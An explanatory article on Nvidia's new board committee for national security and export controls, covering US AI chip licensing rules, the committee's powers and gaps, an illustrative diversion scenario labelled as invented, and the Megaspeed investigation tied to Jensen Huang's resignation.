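# Nvidia's National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee

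## Nvidia, US chip export controls and what a board committee does

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train and run AI, announced that its board had set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. The committee's three members are to oversee the company's national security policies, compliance with US export controls and handling of global trade risks. Five days earlier Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder, had resigned as chief executive over his relationship with a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company. Colette Kress was interim chief executive when the committee was announced. Megaspeed is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Inquisitr's *Nvidia creates 3-member export control panel as Jensen Huang exits* (2026).

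### Why the chips need a licence

US export controls determine which goods and technology may go to which countries, buyers and uses, and when the seller first needs a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for AI chips and issues the licences. BIS first controlled advanced AI chips in October 2022 and revised the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

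The stated reason for the controls is military. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes China using such chips to speed up military decisions and logistics, to run radar, jamming and electronic warfare systems, and to improve the calculations behind nuclear and hypersonic weapons. The same hardware also runs chatbots and drug research, so an official can tell very little about a chip's purpose from the product alone.

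Whether a sale needs a licence therefore depends on several facts at once: how powerful the chip is, where it is going, who is buying it (and where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters), and what the buyer means to do with it. BIS then reviews an application either case by case or under a "presumption of denial", which means that the applicant should expect a refusal. Just before BIS filed a new rule on 16 November 2026, the position was roughly this:

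| Buyer | Licence needed? | How BIS treated an application |
|---|---|---|
| Company in China, chip of the Nvidia H200's class or below, shipped from the US | Yes | Case by case, if the seller met a list of conditions |
| Company in China, more powerful chip | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Company in Singapore or Malaysia with a Chinese parent | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Company in Singapore or Malaysia with no Chinese parent | BIS enforced no general requirement | No application, unless the seller knew of a forbidden use |

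BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026 and replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips, including the H200, that fall below two technical limits. One is a "total processing performance" of 21,000, a score that combines a chip's operations per second with the length of the numbers it works on. The other is a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second.

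To qualify, the seller has to certify that the sales will not delay American customers' orders, and that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample of each shipment before it leaves. The Chinese recipient has to screen its own customers, and the application has to list any remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Chips already abroad do not qualify, so an application to send H200s from Malaysia to China still faces a presumption of denial.

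The rules for countries other than China were confusing. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and would have required licences almost everywhere. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the law was unclear for the next eighteen months, because the abandoned rule had absorbed some older requirements and exporters could not be sure which of those survived.

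One of them mattered a great deal for Southeast Asia. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever that company took delivery. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations, and when BIS stopped enforcing the new rule, some exporters asked whether the old requirement still applied. BIS confirmed that it did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the confusion began. An exporter could perhaps have been honestly unsure in the meantime, though a careful one would have asked before shipping.

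In September 2025 BIS also added a duty for sellers who knew that a foreign party had an owner on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements. They had to determine the size of the listed owner's stake or, if they could not, get any licence the owner's listing required. Six weeks later BIS suspended this duty and the rest of the package until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

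### Why a cloud company in Southeast Asia is a hard case

Diversion is the movement of a controlled product to a buyer, country or use other than the one declared or licensed. In a direct sale to a Chinese company, the seller knows that it needs a licence, and BIS examines the application before anything ships. Until November 2026, a sale to a Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese parent required no application, so BIS did not have to review it beforehand and it was up to the seller to judge the sale.

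That judgement can go wrong when a real buyer with a real address resells the servers, and some months later they are in another country. This is why BIS cares whether a data centre has the electricity, cooling and floor space to run what it has ordered. A company that buys more servers than it can run probably plans to send them elsewhere.

Ownership is harder for an outsider to determine. A company registered in Singapore may be owned by a parent in Shenzhen through several layers of holding companies, and the licence requirement depends on that ultimate parent. BIS treats it as a warning sign when a customer refuses to disclose where its parent is headquartered, or when the seller cannot find out.

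Chinese companies can also use the chips remotely. Cloud companies rent out computing power over the internet, so a customer in Beijing can train a model on servers in Johor without importing anything. Under guidance from May 2025, supplying chips for such an arrangement could require a licence if the seller knew that the cloud company would train models for Chinese firms and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance did not cover ordinary commercial rental. A buyer could therefore keep the chips where it had said it would and still give a Chinese company the computing power that the controls are meant to deny it. BIS (2026) presented its November rule as a way to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's current claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable",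 so it may take a while to settle whether past arrangements were lawful.

### What a seller has to check

*Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, sets out a seller's basic duty, which predates the chip controls. A seller that has received no suspicious information may take the customer's word about who will use the product and where. If it receives suspicious information, or a "red flag", it has to inquire and then weigh everything again with the answers it gets. If doubts remain, it should drop the sale or give BIS the facts, for instance in a licence application.

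Some of the general red flags are purchases that clearly don't fit the buyer's business, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. Others are common in smuggling cases, such as a freight forwarder listed as the final destination, or a buyer who declines installation and training that customers normally want.

In May 2025, BIS added eleven more red flags for AI chips. They include a customer whose website differs suspiciously between its English and other versions, a delivery address that is actually a law office or a virtual office, and a cloud provider that cannot affirm that its users are headquartered outside China. The first and broadest is a customer that had never received advanced chips before October 2022, which is true of every cloud company founded since then. Sellers in the fastest-growing part of the market can therefore rarely say they saw no red flag, so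 the permission to take a customer's word has little practical value there.

BIS also recommended checks on new customers of this kind, especially those outside a group of close US partners. The seller should check when the company was incorporated, who owns it and whether the order fits its line of business. It should also get a signed certificate naming the end user and the intended use, and a written statement that the data centre can run the equipment. BIS calls site visits or audits by an independent third party best practice, and says data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for several thousand top-end chips, merit extra scrutiny. Because these are recommendations, a seller does not break the law merely by failing to visit a data centre, but if the chips later disappear, that failure becomes evidence about what the seller knew.

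Knowledge is central to the export rules because a seller may not go ahead with a transaction when it knows that a violation has happened or is about to. The regulations define knowledge broadly, to include "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", as BIS quoted the definition in a 2004 proposal to change it. Investigators may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. The 2004 proposal would have added the standard of what a "reasonable person" would know, but BIS still applied the "high probability" test two decades later. The NYU blog post *From Peanuts to Elephant Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a recent BIS settlement that was based on what the exporter had reason to know, including its awareness of a high probability, and not only on actual knowledge. The post treats this as an escalation,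 since BIS had seldom used the full reach of its own definition. Another post on NYU's compliance blog traces the wording in the export rules to 1996 and notes that US anti-bribery law has applied the same idea since 1988 to companies that pay bribes through agents and deliberately avoid asking about them.

The law can attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole company. If a sales manager hears from a customer's engineer that half of an order will go on to Shenzhen and tells no one, Nvidia could be liable even if no executive ever heard of it. BIS therefore tells companies to set up procedures for passing such information to "responsible senior officials", and warns that failing to do so may itself look like "self-blinding", its term for deliberately avoiding bad news. Telling the sales force not to discuss final destinations with customers would be a clear example, and BIS would usually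 treat it as an aggravating factor.

### Directors, managers and committees

A company's senior officials are its managers, and the board of directors sits above them. Shareholders elect the board, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Managers run the company every day, while directors meet a handful of times a year and work mostly from papers that managers prepare. The proxy statement (the document sent to shareholders before their annual vote) in Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026) makes management responsible for identifying, evaluating, reducing and reporting on risks, and the board responsible for overseeing how well management does so. Delaware law also requires directors to set up a system for monitoring a company's central risks.

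A board cannot follow everything in four meetings a year, so it delegates continuing tasks to standing committees, which are permanent groups of directors that each work under a written charter. A committee's power depends on how its charter words its duties. Nvidia's audit committee can hire and dismiss the outside accountants and set their fees. Its compensation committee approves the chief executive's pay. Its Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee only recommends who should join the board, and the full board decides. "Oversees" is a vaguer term. Directors who oversee a subject receive reports on it, question the people responsible, bring in outside advisers if they want a second opinion, and take serious matters to the full board. They do not normally approve individual sales.

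Committees like these usually consist of independent directors. Nasdaq, where Nvidia is listed, requires a majority of the board to have no relationship that would interfere with independent judgement. In 2026 Nvidia's board judged that every director except Huang met this test. The test does not consider expertise or length of service, so Tench Coxe and Harvey Jones qualified even though they had served on the board with Huang since he founded the company in 1993.

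An executive session is a meeting of directors without management present. Directors can use it to say what they might not say in front of the chief executive, and to discuss whether they believe what he has told them. Nvidia's independent directors held one at each of the four scheduled board meetings in fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026.

### Nvidia's board before November 2026

At the time of the 2026 proxy statement, Nvidia had ten directors, and an eleventh, Suzanne Nora Johnson, was due to join in July. The board had no chair, which Nvidia said gave each director an equal voice. Instead, the independent directors chose one of their own each year as Lead Director. Stephen Neal, a trial lawyer and former head of the law firm Cooley, held the post at the time. He drew up board agendas with the chief executive, led the executive sessions, and could raise a risk with the full board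 or ask management for specific information. By the November announcement, the board had a chairman, Harvey Jones.

The board had three standing committees, for audit, compensation, and nominations and governance. None dealt mainly with national security or export controls, but export compliance fell under the nominating committee, whose duties included overseeing "policies and practices on governmental relations, trade compliance, regulatory matters, and related risks". Neal chaired that committee, and its other members were John Dabiri, Harvey Jones, Melissa Lora and Mark Stevens. Neal and Dabiri now also sit on the new oversight committee.

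Five directors therefore already had the job before November 2026. The arrangement can still be criticised because they also searched for new board members, assessed the board's performance, reviewed the company's sustainability work, approved transactions with related parties, handled shareholder proposals and monitored the anonymous tip line. They met three times in fiscal 2026. Within roughly those twelve months, BIS stopped enforcing one worldwide licensing rule, published its eleven new warning signs, issued and then suspended the rule on owners, and rewrote its policy on the H200. Data centre products, the business at stake, brought in $194 billion of Nvidia's $216 billion in revenue that year.

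The full board kept regulation and compliance on its own list of major risks and could get updates on trade compliance directly from management, so three meetings do not prove neglect. A list of agenda topics also doesn't show how long the directors spent on export controls.

Below the board, Nvidia already had a National Security Team and a Global Trade Compliance Team. It had no Chief Compliance Officer, the executive responsible for overall compliance at many large companies. Instead, senior managers monitored the main risks in their own areas, and internal audit staff ran an annual risk assessment for management. Reporting to the board was clearer for information security, because a Chief Security Officer and their team regularly briefed the audit committee. Critics had noticed the board's role in export compliance well before Huang's resignation. A June 2026 letter on the Senate Banking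 Committee's website cited recent indictments and allegations of chip diversion, and questioned whether Nvidia's directors were exercising "meaningful oversight" of its compliance with export controls.

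## What the board set up on 17 November 2026

Nvidia announced the oversight committee in a four-paragraph press release, including a one-paragraph quotation. Most of what outsiders know about the committee's remit comes from that release, so its exact wording matters more than usual.

### Three subjects

The committee covers national security policies, export control compliance and global trade risk, but Nvidia did not define these terms. Export control compliance is the clearest, because BIS's rules set most of what the company has to do. National security policies presumably also cover conduct that is legal but unwise, such as what executives tell foreign customers in private, or how employees respond when a foreign intelligence service approaches them.

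Global trade risk is at least partly about money, because a new rule can close a market within days. Nvidia's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026), the proxy statement from May, reports that the top revenue goal in the executives' bonus plan fell automatically from $190 billion to $160 billion after the government put extra controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. The same three directors will therefore watch both whether Nvidia obeys the controls and how much business it loses to them. This could work well if it helps them notice when commercial pressure starts to affect compliance. But only compliance is a legal duty, and Nvidia did not explain how the committee should weigh it against lost business.

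Nvidia also did not say whether the nominating committee would remain responsible for trade compliance and relations with governments, although the board cited better engagement with government as a reason for creating the new committee. The audit committee and the full board oversee information security, so an attempt by a foreign intelligence service to steal chip designs could concern several groups of directors.

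The division of responsibilities between committees was already hard for outsiders to follow. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, addressed her June letter about chip diversion to the chair of the audit committee and called the matter "squarely within the Audit Committee's authority". In its proxy statement, published three weeks earlier, Nvidia had assigned trade compliance to the nominating committee. Warren had some basis for her view, since the audit committee also handles legal compliance where it affects the accounts. Senators who write about chip diversion in future will know which committee to address.

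### Two teams with two bosses

Under the announcement, Nvidia's existing National Security Team and Global Trade Compliance Team would now report directly to the committee, and also "to Interim CEO, Colette Kress, on day-to-day operations".

This wording can be read in two ways. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia's board sets up an export control committee after Huang's exit*, took it to mean that the teams report to the committee in general and to Kress on daily work. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia's interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance*, wrote that they report to both the committee and Kress on day-to-day operations. Stanciuc's reading is more likely, because three part-time directors could not run the daily work of two departments. On that reading, Kress hears first about a problem that comes up in daily work, and the committee may get a summary some weeks later.

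Even so, the direct line is probably the most valuable part of the announcement. When compliance staff report only to the chief executive, the directors depend on that person to pass on bad news. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned over his relationship with a former executive of a customer, so the board had an obvious reason to want its own source of information.

How useful the reporting line is depends on who controls the careers of the people using it. If the chief executive decides an employee's promotion, bonus and dismissal, the employee takes a risk by contradicting the chief executive in front of the directors, even if the employee reports to the committee. Nvidia did not say who would hire and dismiss the two teams' leaders or set their pay, nor did it name the leaders or give the size of the teams. The committee is to oversee "ongoing efforts to enhance" the teams, which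 could mean anything from adding a training course to hiring fifty investigators.

Kress's job as Nvidia's longtime finance chief made her an awkward choice of daily supervisor. She reported the company's sales to investors while supervising the staff who might refuse a sale. The annual cash bonus for Nvidia's top executives, including Kress, depended on revenue in fiscal 2026 and paid out at twice the target. The bonus formula did adjust when the government tightened the rules on the H20, which would have reduced the executives' incentive to resent that control, but it would presumably not adjust when Nvidia's own staff turn a customer away.

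The arrangement with Kress lasted six days, until Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. A week later, Nvidia announced that a new compliance chief would report to Huang and the board, rather than through a committee as previously planned, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026).

### Meetings and outside experts

The committee is to meet at least quarterly, both with management and in executive session. That minimum is only one more meeting a year than the nominating committee held in fiscal 2026, but the new committee can devote all of its meetings to national security and export controls. It would surely need to meet more often in its first months.

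The executive sessions may matter more than the number of meetings. Nvidia's audit committee uses its own to meet the leaders of the company's main control functions, and Nvidia says this gives the committee direct access to them and a way to check whether they have enough staff. A head of trade compliance who thinks the team is too small, or that sales managers are pressuring it, needs a private hearing like this. The announcement contains no promise of one, and the new committee's executive sessions might include only the three directors.

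Nvidia also promised independent outside experts in law, national security and trade compliance. Under its existing policies, the board's principal committees can hire advisers of their choice at the company's expense, without consent from management or the full board. If those policies cover the new committee, the chief executive cannot block an adviser or insist on a friendlier one.

Nvidia did not name any expert or firm, or say what the experts would do. Advising directors on what a new BIS rule requires is different from testing whether the company follows it, for example by reviewing a hundred past orders and visiting the data centres that supposedly received them. In June, Warren had asked whether the audit committee had ever conducted an independent evaluation of Nvidia's export control programme. A plan to "work closely with" experts doesn't commit anyone to such an evaluation, though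 it would be odd not to ask them for one.

These advisers are separate from the lawyers looking into Huang's case. Nvidia's independent directors had already retained Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, for that work. The investigation committee is temporary and must establish what happened, while the oversight committee's work is continuing and includes no announced duty to investigate past events.

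### Suzanne Nora Johnson, Stephen Neal and John Dabiri

Suzanne Nora Johnson, the chair, had been a director for four months. When Nvidia (2026) named her to the board in May, it said she had spent two decades at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, where she ran global research and the healthcare business and became vice chairman. She has a law degree from Harvard, chairs the audit committee at the drug company Pfizer, and sits on Pfizer's regulatory and compliance committee. She had recently stepped down as board chair of the software company Intuit.

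The Pfizer work is probably her most relevant experience. A drug company, like a chip company, can lose a great deal of money and reputation if its sales force ignores the rules, and its directors learn to ask what evidence supports the compliance department's claims. Because she was new to Nvidia, she had few past decisions to defend, but she had also had little time to learn how the company sold its products or which managers to trust. Shareholders had not yet voted on her, because the board appointed her to a new seat that was not up for election at the June 2026 meeting.

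Stephen Neal, 77, has been a director since 2019. He has tried cases, advised many boards, and helped clients manage internal and government investigations. He chaired the board of the clothing company Levi Strauss for ten years. Of the three members, he would best understand what prosecutors or BIS might ask Nvidia to produce, and when directors should stop relying on management's lawyers and hire their own.

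As chair of the nominating committee, Neal also knows better than most directors what management told the board about diversion. But if the new committee concludes that the earlier oversight was poor, he will be judging his own work. John Dabiri has less of this problem because he joined the nominating committee only after the June 2025 annual meeting.

Dabiri, 46, is a professor of aeronautics and mechanical engineering at the California Institute of Technology and has been an Nvidia director since 2020. He researches fluid mechanics, energy and biology. He served on President Biden's council of science advisers and the energy secretary's advisory board until January 2025. As an engineer, he can ask useful questions about whether a building could cool the servers a customer has ordered. Nvidia credits him with technical knowledge and familiarity with emerging technologies in its proxy statement's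 table of directors' skills, but not with regulatory, legal or risk management experience.

None of the three has a listed post in export licensing, customs enforcement or intelligence. Published biographies are selective, so one of them may have handled an export case that Nvidia left out, most likely in Neal's investigations. The proxy statement's biographies of the other directors list no such post either. Their careers were in venture capital, chip design software, marketing, restaurants and pharmaceuticals. To get a member with that background in export controls or intelligence, the board would have had to recruit someone, which usually takes months.

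The members will therefore depend heavily on outside experts, as directors normally do. The choice of experts matters more here than it does for Nvidia's audit committee, which has three qualified financial experts among its own members. A former licensing official on the committee could tell when a reassuring presentation had left out the difficult issues. Without one, the directors need advisers who will attend the meetings and interrupt when that happens.

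Neal and Dabiri also sit on the nominating committee, Dabiri sits on the compensation committee as well, and Nvidia expected Nora Johnson to join the audit committee in July. This overlap could help, since at least one of the three would hear most of what the other committees learn about export problems. Unless Nvidia has changed its policy, directors get no extra pay for chairing or joining a committee.

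### The reasons the board gave

In the announcement, Nvidia attributed the decision to a "further commitment" by the board to engage with relevant parts of government and demonstrate high standards of governance. Harvey Jones, who had become the company's first board chair when Huang resigned, said that advanced chips and the arrival of superintelligence create "unprecedented challenges for national security", and that Nvidia has "both a responsibility and an opportunity to lead the industry" in meeting them. He promised to work with government and industry on a framework to protect national security while technology continues to advance.

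Jones described an industry-wide problem that Nvidia would help to solve. He did not suggest that anything had gone wrong at Nvidia, and he did not mention Megaspeed, Huang's resignation or any chip that may have reached China. CBS News' *Nvidia's board forms export oversight panel after scrutiny over China chip sales*, however, linked the decision to growing concern that Nvidia had allowed restricted products to reach China, and Stanciuc connected it with pressure on the board from Washington.

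The omission reveals little about the directors' motives. A company facing an investigation has good legal reasons not to write "we failed to check our customers" in a press release, whatever its directors believe. The word "further" also has some support. After its fiscal 2026 self-evaluation, in which outside lawyers interviewed each director, the board had resolved to focus on geopolitical and regulatory risks and on government affairs, among other subjects. So the board had identified the general problem before the scandal but, as far as the May proxy statement shows, had not decided that the problem needed its own committee.

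If the board had named a specific failure, such as nobody checking whether customers' data centres could run what they bought, outsiders could later ask whether the committee had fixed it. It is much harder to check whether the committee has met an aim like Jones's, which is to demonstrate high standards.

### The charter and other missing details

The announcement mentions no charter for the oversight committee, and neither Estrada nor Stanciuc cites one. Nvidia's *Board of Directors* web page links to the company's governance documents and a list of its committees, which is where shareholders would expect to find it. The board may well have adopted a charter, but until its terms are public, the best guide to what is missing is a comparison with the committees Nvidia already had:

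| Matter | Nvidia's three older committees | The oversight committee, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Written charter | All three have one on Nvidia's website | No mention |
| Outside advisers | Each can hire them at company expense without management's consent | Will retain experts, on unstated terms |
| Hiring and dismissal | The audit committee hires and dismisses the outside accountants | No mention of the two teams' leaders |
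| Pay | The compensation committee approves executives' pay | No mention of the two teams' leaders |
| Separate budget | None described | No mention |
| Power to stop a sale | None described | No mention |
| Public account of its work | The proxy statement gives meeting numbers and main topics, and the audit and compensation committees also publish reports | No mention |

Some of these gaps are less serious than they look. Press releases rarely include a charter's details, and none of the older committees had a stated power to stop a sale either. A separate budget would help pay for site visits in Malaysia and Thailand, but Nvidia, with an annual operating income of $130 billion, can afford them without one.

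The omission of hiring and pay is more worrying. Outside accountants know that the audit committee can dismiss them and the finance chief can't, so they have less to fear from telling the finance chief that a figure is wrong. A head of trade compliance would have similar protection if the oversight committee had to approve their dismissal or any cut to their pay. Nvidia could add this requirement to a charter in one sentence.

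Public reporting may improve even if Nvidia makes no new promises. The company published its last proxy statement in May 2026, six months before the committee existed. The next one, due in spring 2027 if Nvidia keeps to its usual calendar, should give the committee's membership, duties and number of meetings. It will probably not reveal how many orders the committee examined or whether the committee disagreed with management. The 2026 proxy statement described the nominating committee's work on export controls only as "trade compliance and regulatory matters" in a list of agenda topics.

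### An invented order

The following example is invented. On 18 November 2026, the day after the announcement, a Singapore cloud company called Kallang Compute orders $1 billion of servers from Nvidia for a data centre in Johor, across the border in Malaysia. Kallang is two years old and has no Chinese parent on paper. An analyst on the Global Trade Compliance Team compares the order with the data centre's electricity contract. The site can supply 15 megawatts, and the servers would need about 40. For simplicity, the example leaves out the rule on remote access that BIS had filed two days before, and the sale needs no licence as long as the chips stay in Johor and serve no forbidden use.

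The analyst has found a red flag, so Nvidia can no longer rely on Kallang's word alone. The analyst tells the head of the team, and the team asks Kallang where the other 25 megawatts will come from, as a competent compliance department would have done before 17 November.

At some exporters, compliance staff can place a hold in the ordering system that the sales department cannot lift. Neither the announcement nor the proxy statement's account of risk management shows whether Nvidia's team can freeze an order this way while it waits for a reply. This is probably the most important gap in the public record, because a hold takes effect within minutes and a committee of directors may not meet for three months.

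If the head of the team thinks the problem is serious enough, the next step is to raise it with Kress. As chief executive, she can stop the order or let it go ahead. Suppose Kallang answers that a second hall will open in March and sends a letter from a builder. Kress accepts this, but the head of the team does not, because the servers are due to arrive in January and there would be nowhere to run most of them.

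Here the new reporting line could change the outcome. The head of the team can call Nora Johnson without Kress's permission, and need not feel disloyal, because the board itself set up the line. But Nvidia announced no rule about when the team has to use it. A threshold based on order value would not help much, since Nvidia took in $1 billion about every two days in fiscal 2026. If all of that year's data centre revenue had come from $1 billion orders, nearly fifty would have gone through between quarterly meetings. A rule based on the type of warning would work better, such as a requirement to tell the committee whenever the chief executive overrules the compliance team.

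Suppose the head of the team does call, and Nora Johnson convenes the committee without Kress and sends an outside expert to Johor, who finds an empty field where the second hall should be. The three directors can tell Kress that they oppose the sale. It is not public whether they can order her to cancel it. If they can't, they can take the matter to the full board, which can give a chief executive instructions and, as a last resort, dismiss her. Few chief executives would ship a billion dollars of servers against the written objection of three directors, so the committee's lack of a stated veto may matter less than the doubt about whether the team can hold an order.

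If the head of the team sides with Kress, the analyst can still use Nvidia's anonymous hotline. A report about Kallang might go first to the nominating committee, because it sets the procedures for complaints about breaches of the code of conduct. Neal and Dabiri sit on both committees, so the oversight committee would probably hear of the report, but Nvidia has announced no procedure for passing it on.

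Nvidia has much less evidence to follow if Kallang buys its servers from a manufacturer that has already bought the chips, because Nvidia's analyst may never see the electricity contract. Warren's letter described a case involving such a supply chain, in which the Justice Department in March 2026 charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $510 million of servers containing restricted Nvidia products to China. The oversight committee can press Nvidia's managers to demand better information from server makers and to stop supplying those that refuse, but it has no authority over another company's staff or shipments.

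Even if the committee stops the Kallang sale, outsiders may never hear about it. Nvidia might give BIS the facts, and BIS could then warn other sellers. Without that warning, Kallang could take its order to a server maker that doesn't know about the empty field.

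## Megaspeed and the resignation of Jensen Huang

Megaspeed resembled the fictional Kallang Compute. It was a young Singapore cloud company with no Chinese parent on paper, it sent its servers to Malaysia and Indonesia, and it bought more chips than its known data centres seemed able to run. But Megaspeed's purchases were several times larger, and the woman who ran it knew Nvidia's chief executive personally.

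### A games developer's overseas arm

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese video game developer, and was registered in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International, according to the Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026). In March 2023, five months after the first US controls on AI chips, it took its present name and all its shares went to Huang Le Limited, a company in the British Virgin Islands. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident who is not related to Jensen Huang.

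Accounts differ on how close 7Road was to the Chinese state. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (October 2025) described it as a gaming and cloud company with ties to state-backed investors. That same month, Republican Senator Tom Cotton called it "Chinese government-owned" in *Cotton to Lutnick* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2025). If a state fund held only a small stake, that would fit the newspaper's description but not the senator's.

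Megaspeed changed hands again in November 2023. Alice Huang was no longer listed as a director, and her shares went to an entity owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean businessman also known as James Tan. Four days later Megaspeed became an official Nvidia partner, Thairath Online reported. The licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents took effect the same month, and a Singaporean owner put Megaspeed more clearly outside that rule. The sale may have been an attempt to get round the rule, or the founder may have sold after noticing that American suppliers preferred a local owner.

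The sale does not seem to have changed who ran the company. US and Singaporean officials say Alice Huang was its chief executive in June 2025, nineteen months after she stopped being listed as a director. The Singaporean officials also call her its chairperson and one of its key controllers. An Nvidia employee who checked only the public register would have found Tan listed instead of Huang.

### $4.6 billion of chips

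In 2024 Alice Huang attended a party with Jensen Huang at Computex, a trade fair in Taipei, after committing to buy $2 billion of Nvidia processors over the following year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China*. Most of the chips came through the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US had sanctioned for aiding China's military, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a digest of the Times article. US restrictions on a listed company did not automatically extend to its subsidiaries at the time, so these purchases may well have been lawful, but they should still have prompted questions at Nvidia.

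By November 2025 Megaspeed's imports since 2023 had risen to at least $4.6 billion, or about 136,000 chips, according to Thairath Online, which cited Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. More than half were Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's latest series, which the US did not allow in China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit networks through public records, gives the same total for 2022 to 2025. It also cites reports by Bloomberg and the Times that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia.

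Megaspeed was a valuable customer for Nvidia but not an essential one. Even if all $4.6 billion had gone to Nvidia in a single year, it would have made up about 2.4% of the company's data centre revenue in fiscal 2026.

Megaspeed's accounts were also unusual. Its assets grew roughly ninetyfold during 2024, to almost $3 billion, and its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million. Low revenue is normal in a cloud company's first year, because it has to buy machines before it can rent them out. But Megaspeed had no revenue in 2023, so it must have obtained billions of dollars from other sources, and a careful seller would want to know who provided the money.

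### Washington and Singapore investigate

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. These dates come from a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), issued on 16 November. The departments did not say whether Nvidia acted on its own initiative, or whether the ban also covered server makers that had already bought Nvidia's chips. The second question matters because Megaspeed bought mainly through one such server maker. Nvidia did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Reuters, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026).

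Nvidia already knew that servers sometimes went missing in Southeast Asia. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) cited a December 2024 report that Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell to audit their customers there and check that they still had the servers they had bought.

Singapore's police and customs service began their own investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025. In March, the home affairs minister said that the server fraud inquiry had followed an anonymous tip, not a foreign government's request. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. Its police were looking for fraud under local law, particularly false declarations about where servers were going. The servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone somewhere else.

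On 24 June 2025, US agents from BIS carried out a "post-shipment verification" at Megaspeed, a check that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. Megaspeed had agreed to the check, and Alice Huang was present. Singapore's police interviewed her the same day and took her passport. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes the visit as the first time Singapore learned that the US was interested in her or the company.

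Neither the ministry nor the two US departments gave the result of the check in their November 2026 statements. Comparing the number of chips the agents found with the number Megaspeed had bought would largely show whether any had been diverted. The Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation after the visit, which suggests that the agents were not fully reassured.

Singapore's police needed records from Super Micro, which the ministry says cooperated only to a limited extent. They asked US authorities for help in July 2025 and repeatedly from September, but had received little by November 2026. In February 2026 the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, barred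 her from re-entering Singapore and returned her passport on 26 February. She left the same day.

The police reached this outcome without many of the records they had asked for, so it doesn't clear her or Megaspeed. It doesn't show smuggling either, since someone who hides her role in a company may only be hiding who owns it. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, though none of the six has been in Singapore since it began. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed in late November that the investigation would continue, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

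### Nvidia's own checks

When the Times article appeared in October 2025, an Nvidia spokesperson said the company had held its own inquiry and had not found "any reason to believe products have been diverted", according to Newsio, which reprinted a CNBC report. The spokesperson said Nvidia staff had visited several Megaspeed sites again that week and confirmed that Megaspeed was running "a small commercial cloud", as US rules allowed.

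By then Megaspeed had been on Nvidia's no-sell list for four months. That is consistent with the spokesperson's answer, since a company can stop selling to a customer as a precaution without having found proof against it. But the answer would have left most readers thinking that Nvidia had few concerns.

The word "small" is also hard to reconcile with the customs data. If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 136,000 chips need roughly 200 megawatts. That is about twenty times the power at which BIS recommends extra scrutiny of a data centre. Some of the chips may still have been in boxes or on order in October, but a cloud that could use most of them would not be small.

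A site visit can confirm that a data centre exists and has servers. To find out whether any are missing, the visitors have to count them, check the serial numbers and compare the list with everything the customer bought, including from other companies. In its quoted remarks, Nvidia describes visits and observations, but not a count. Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, told the Times that Megaspeed's ownership claims and possible ties to sanctioned companies were among "many red flags" that should have made Nvidia's executives think again.

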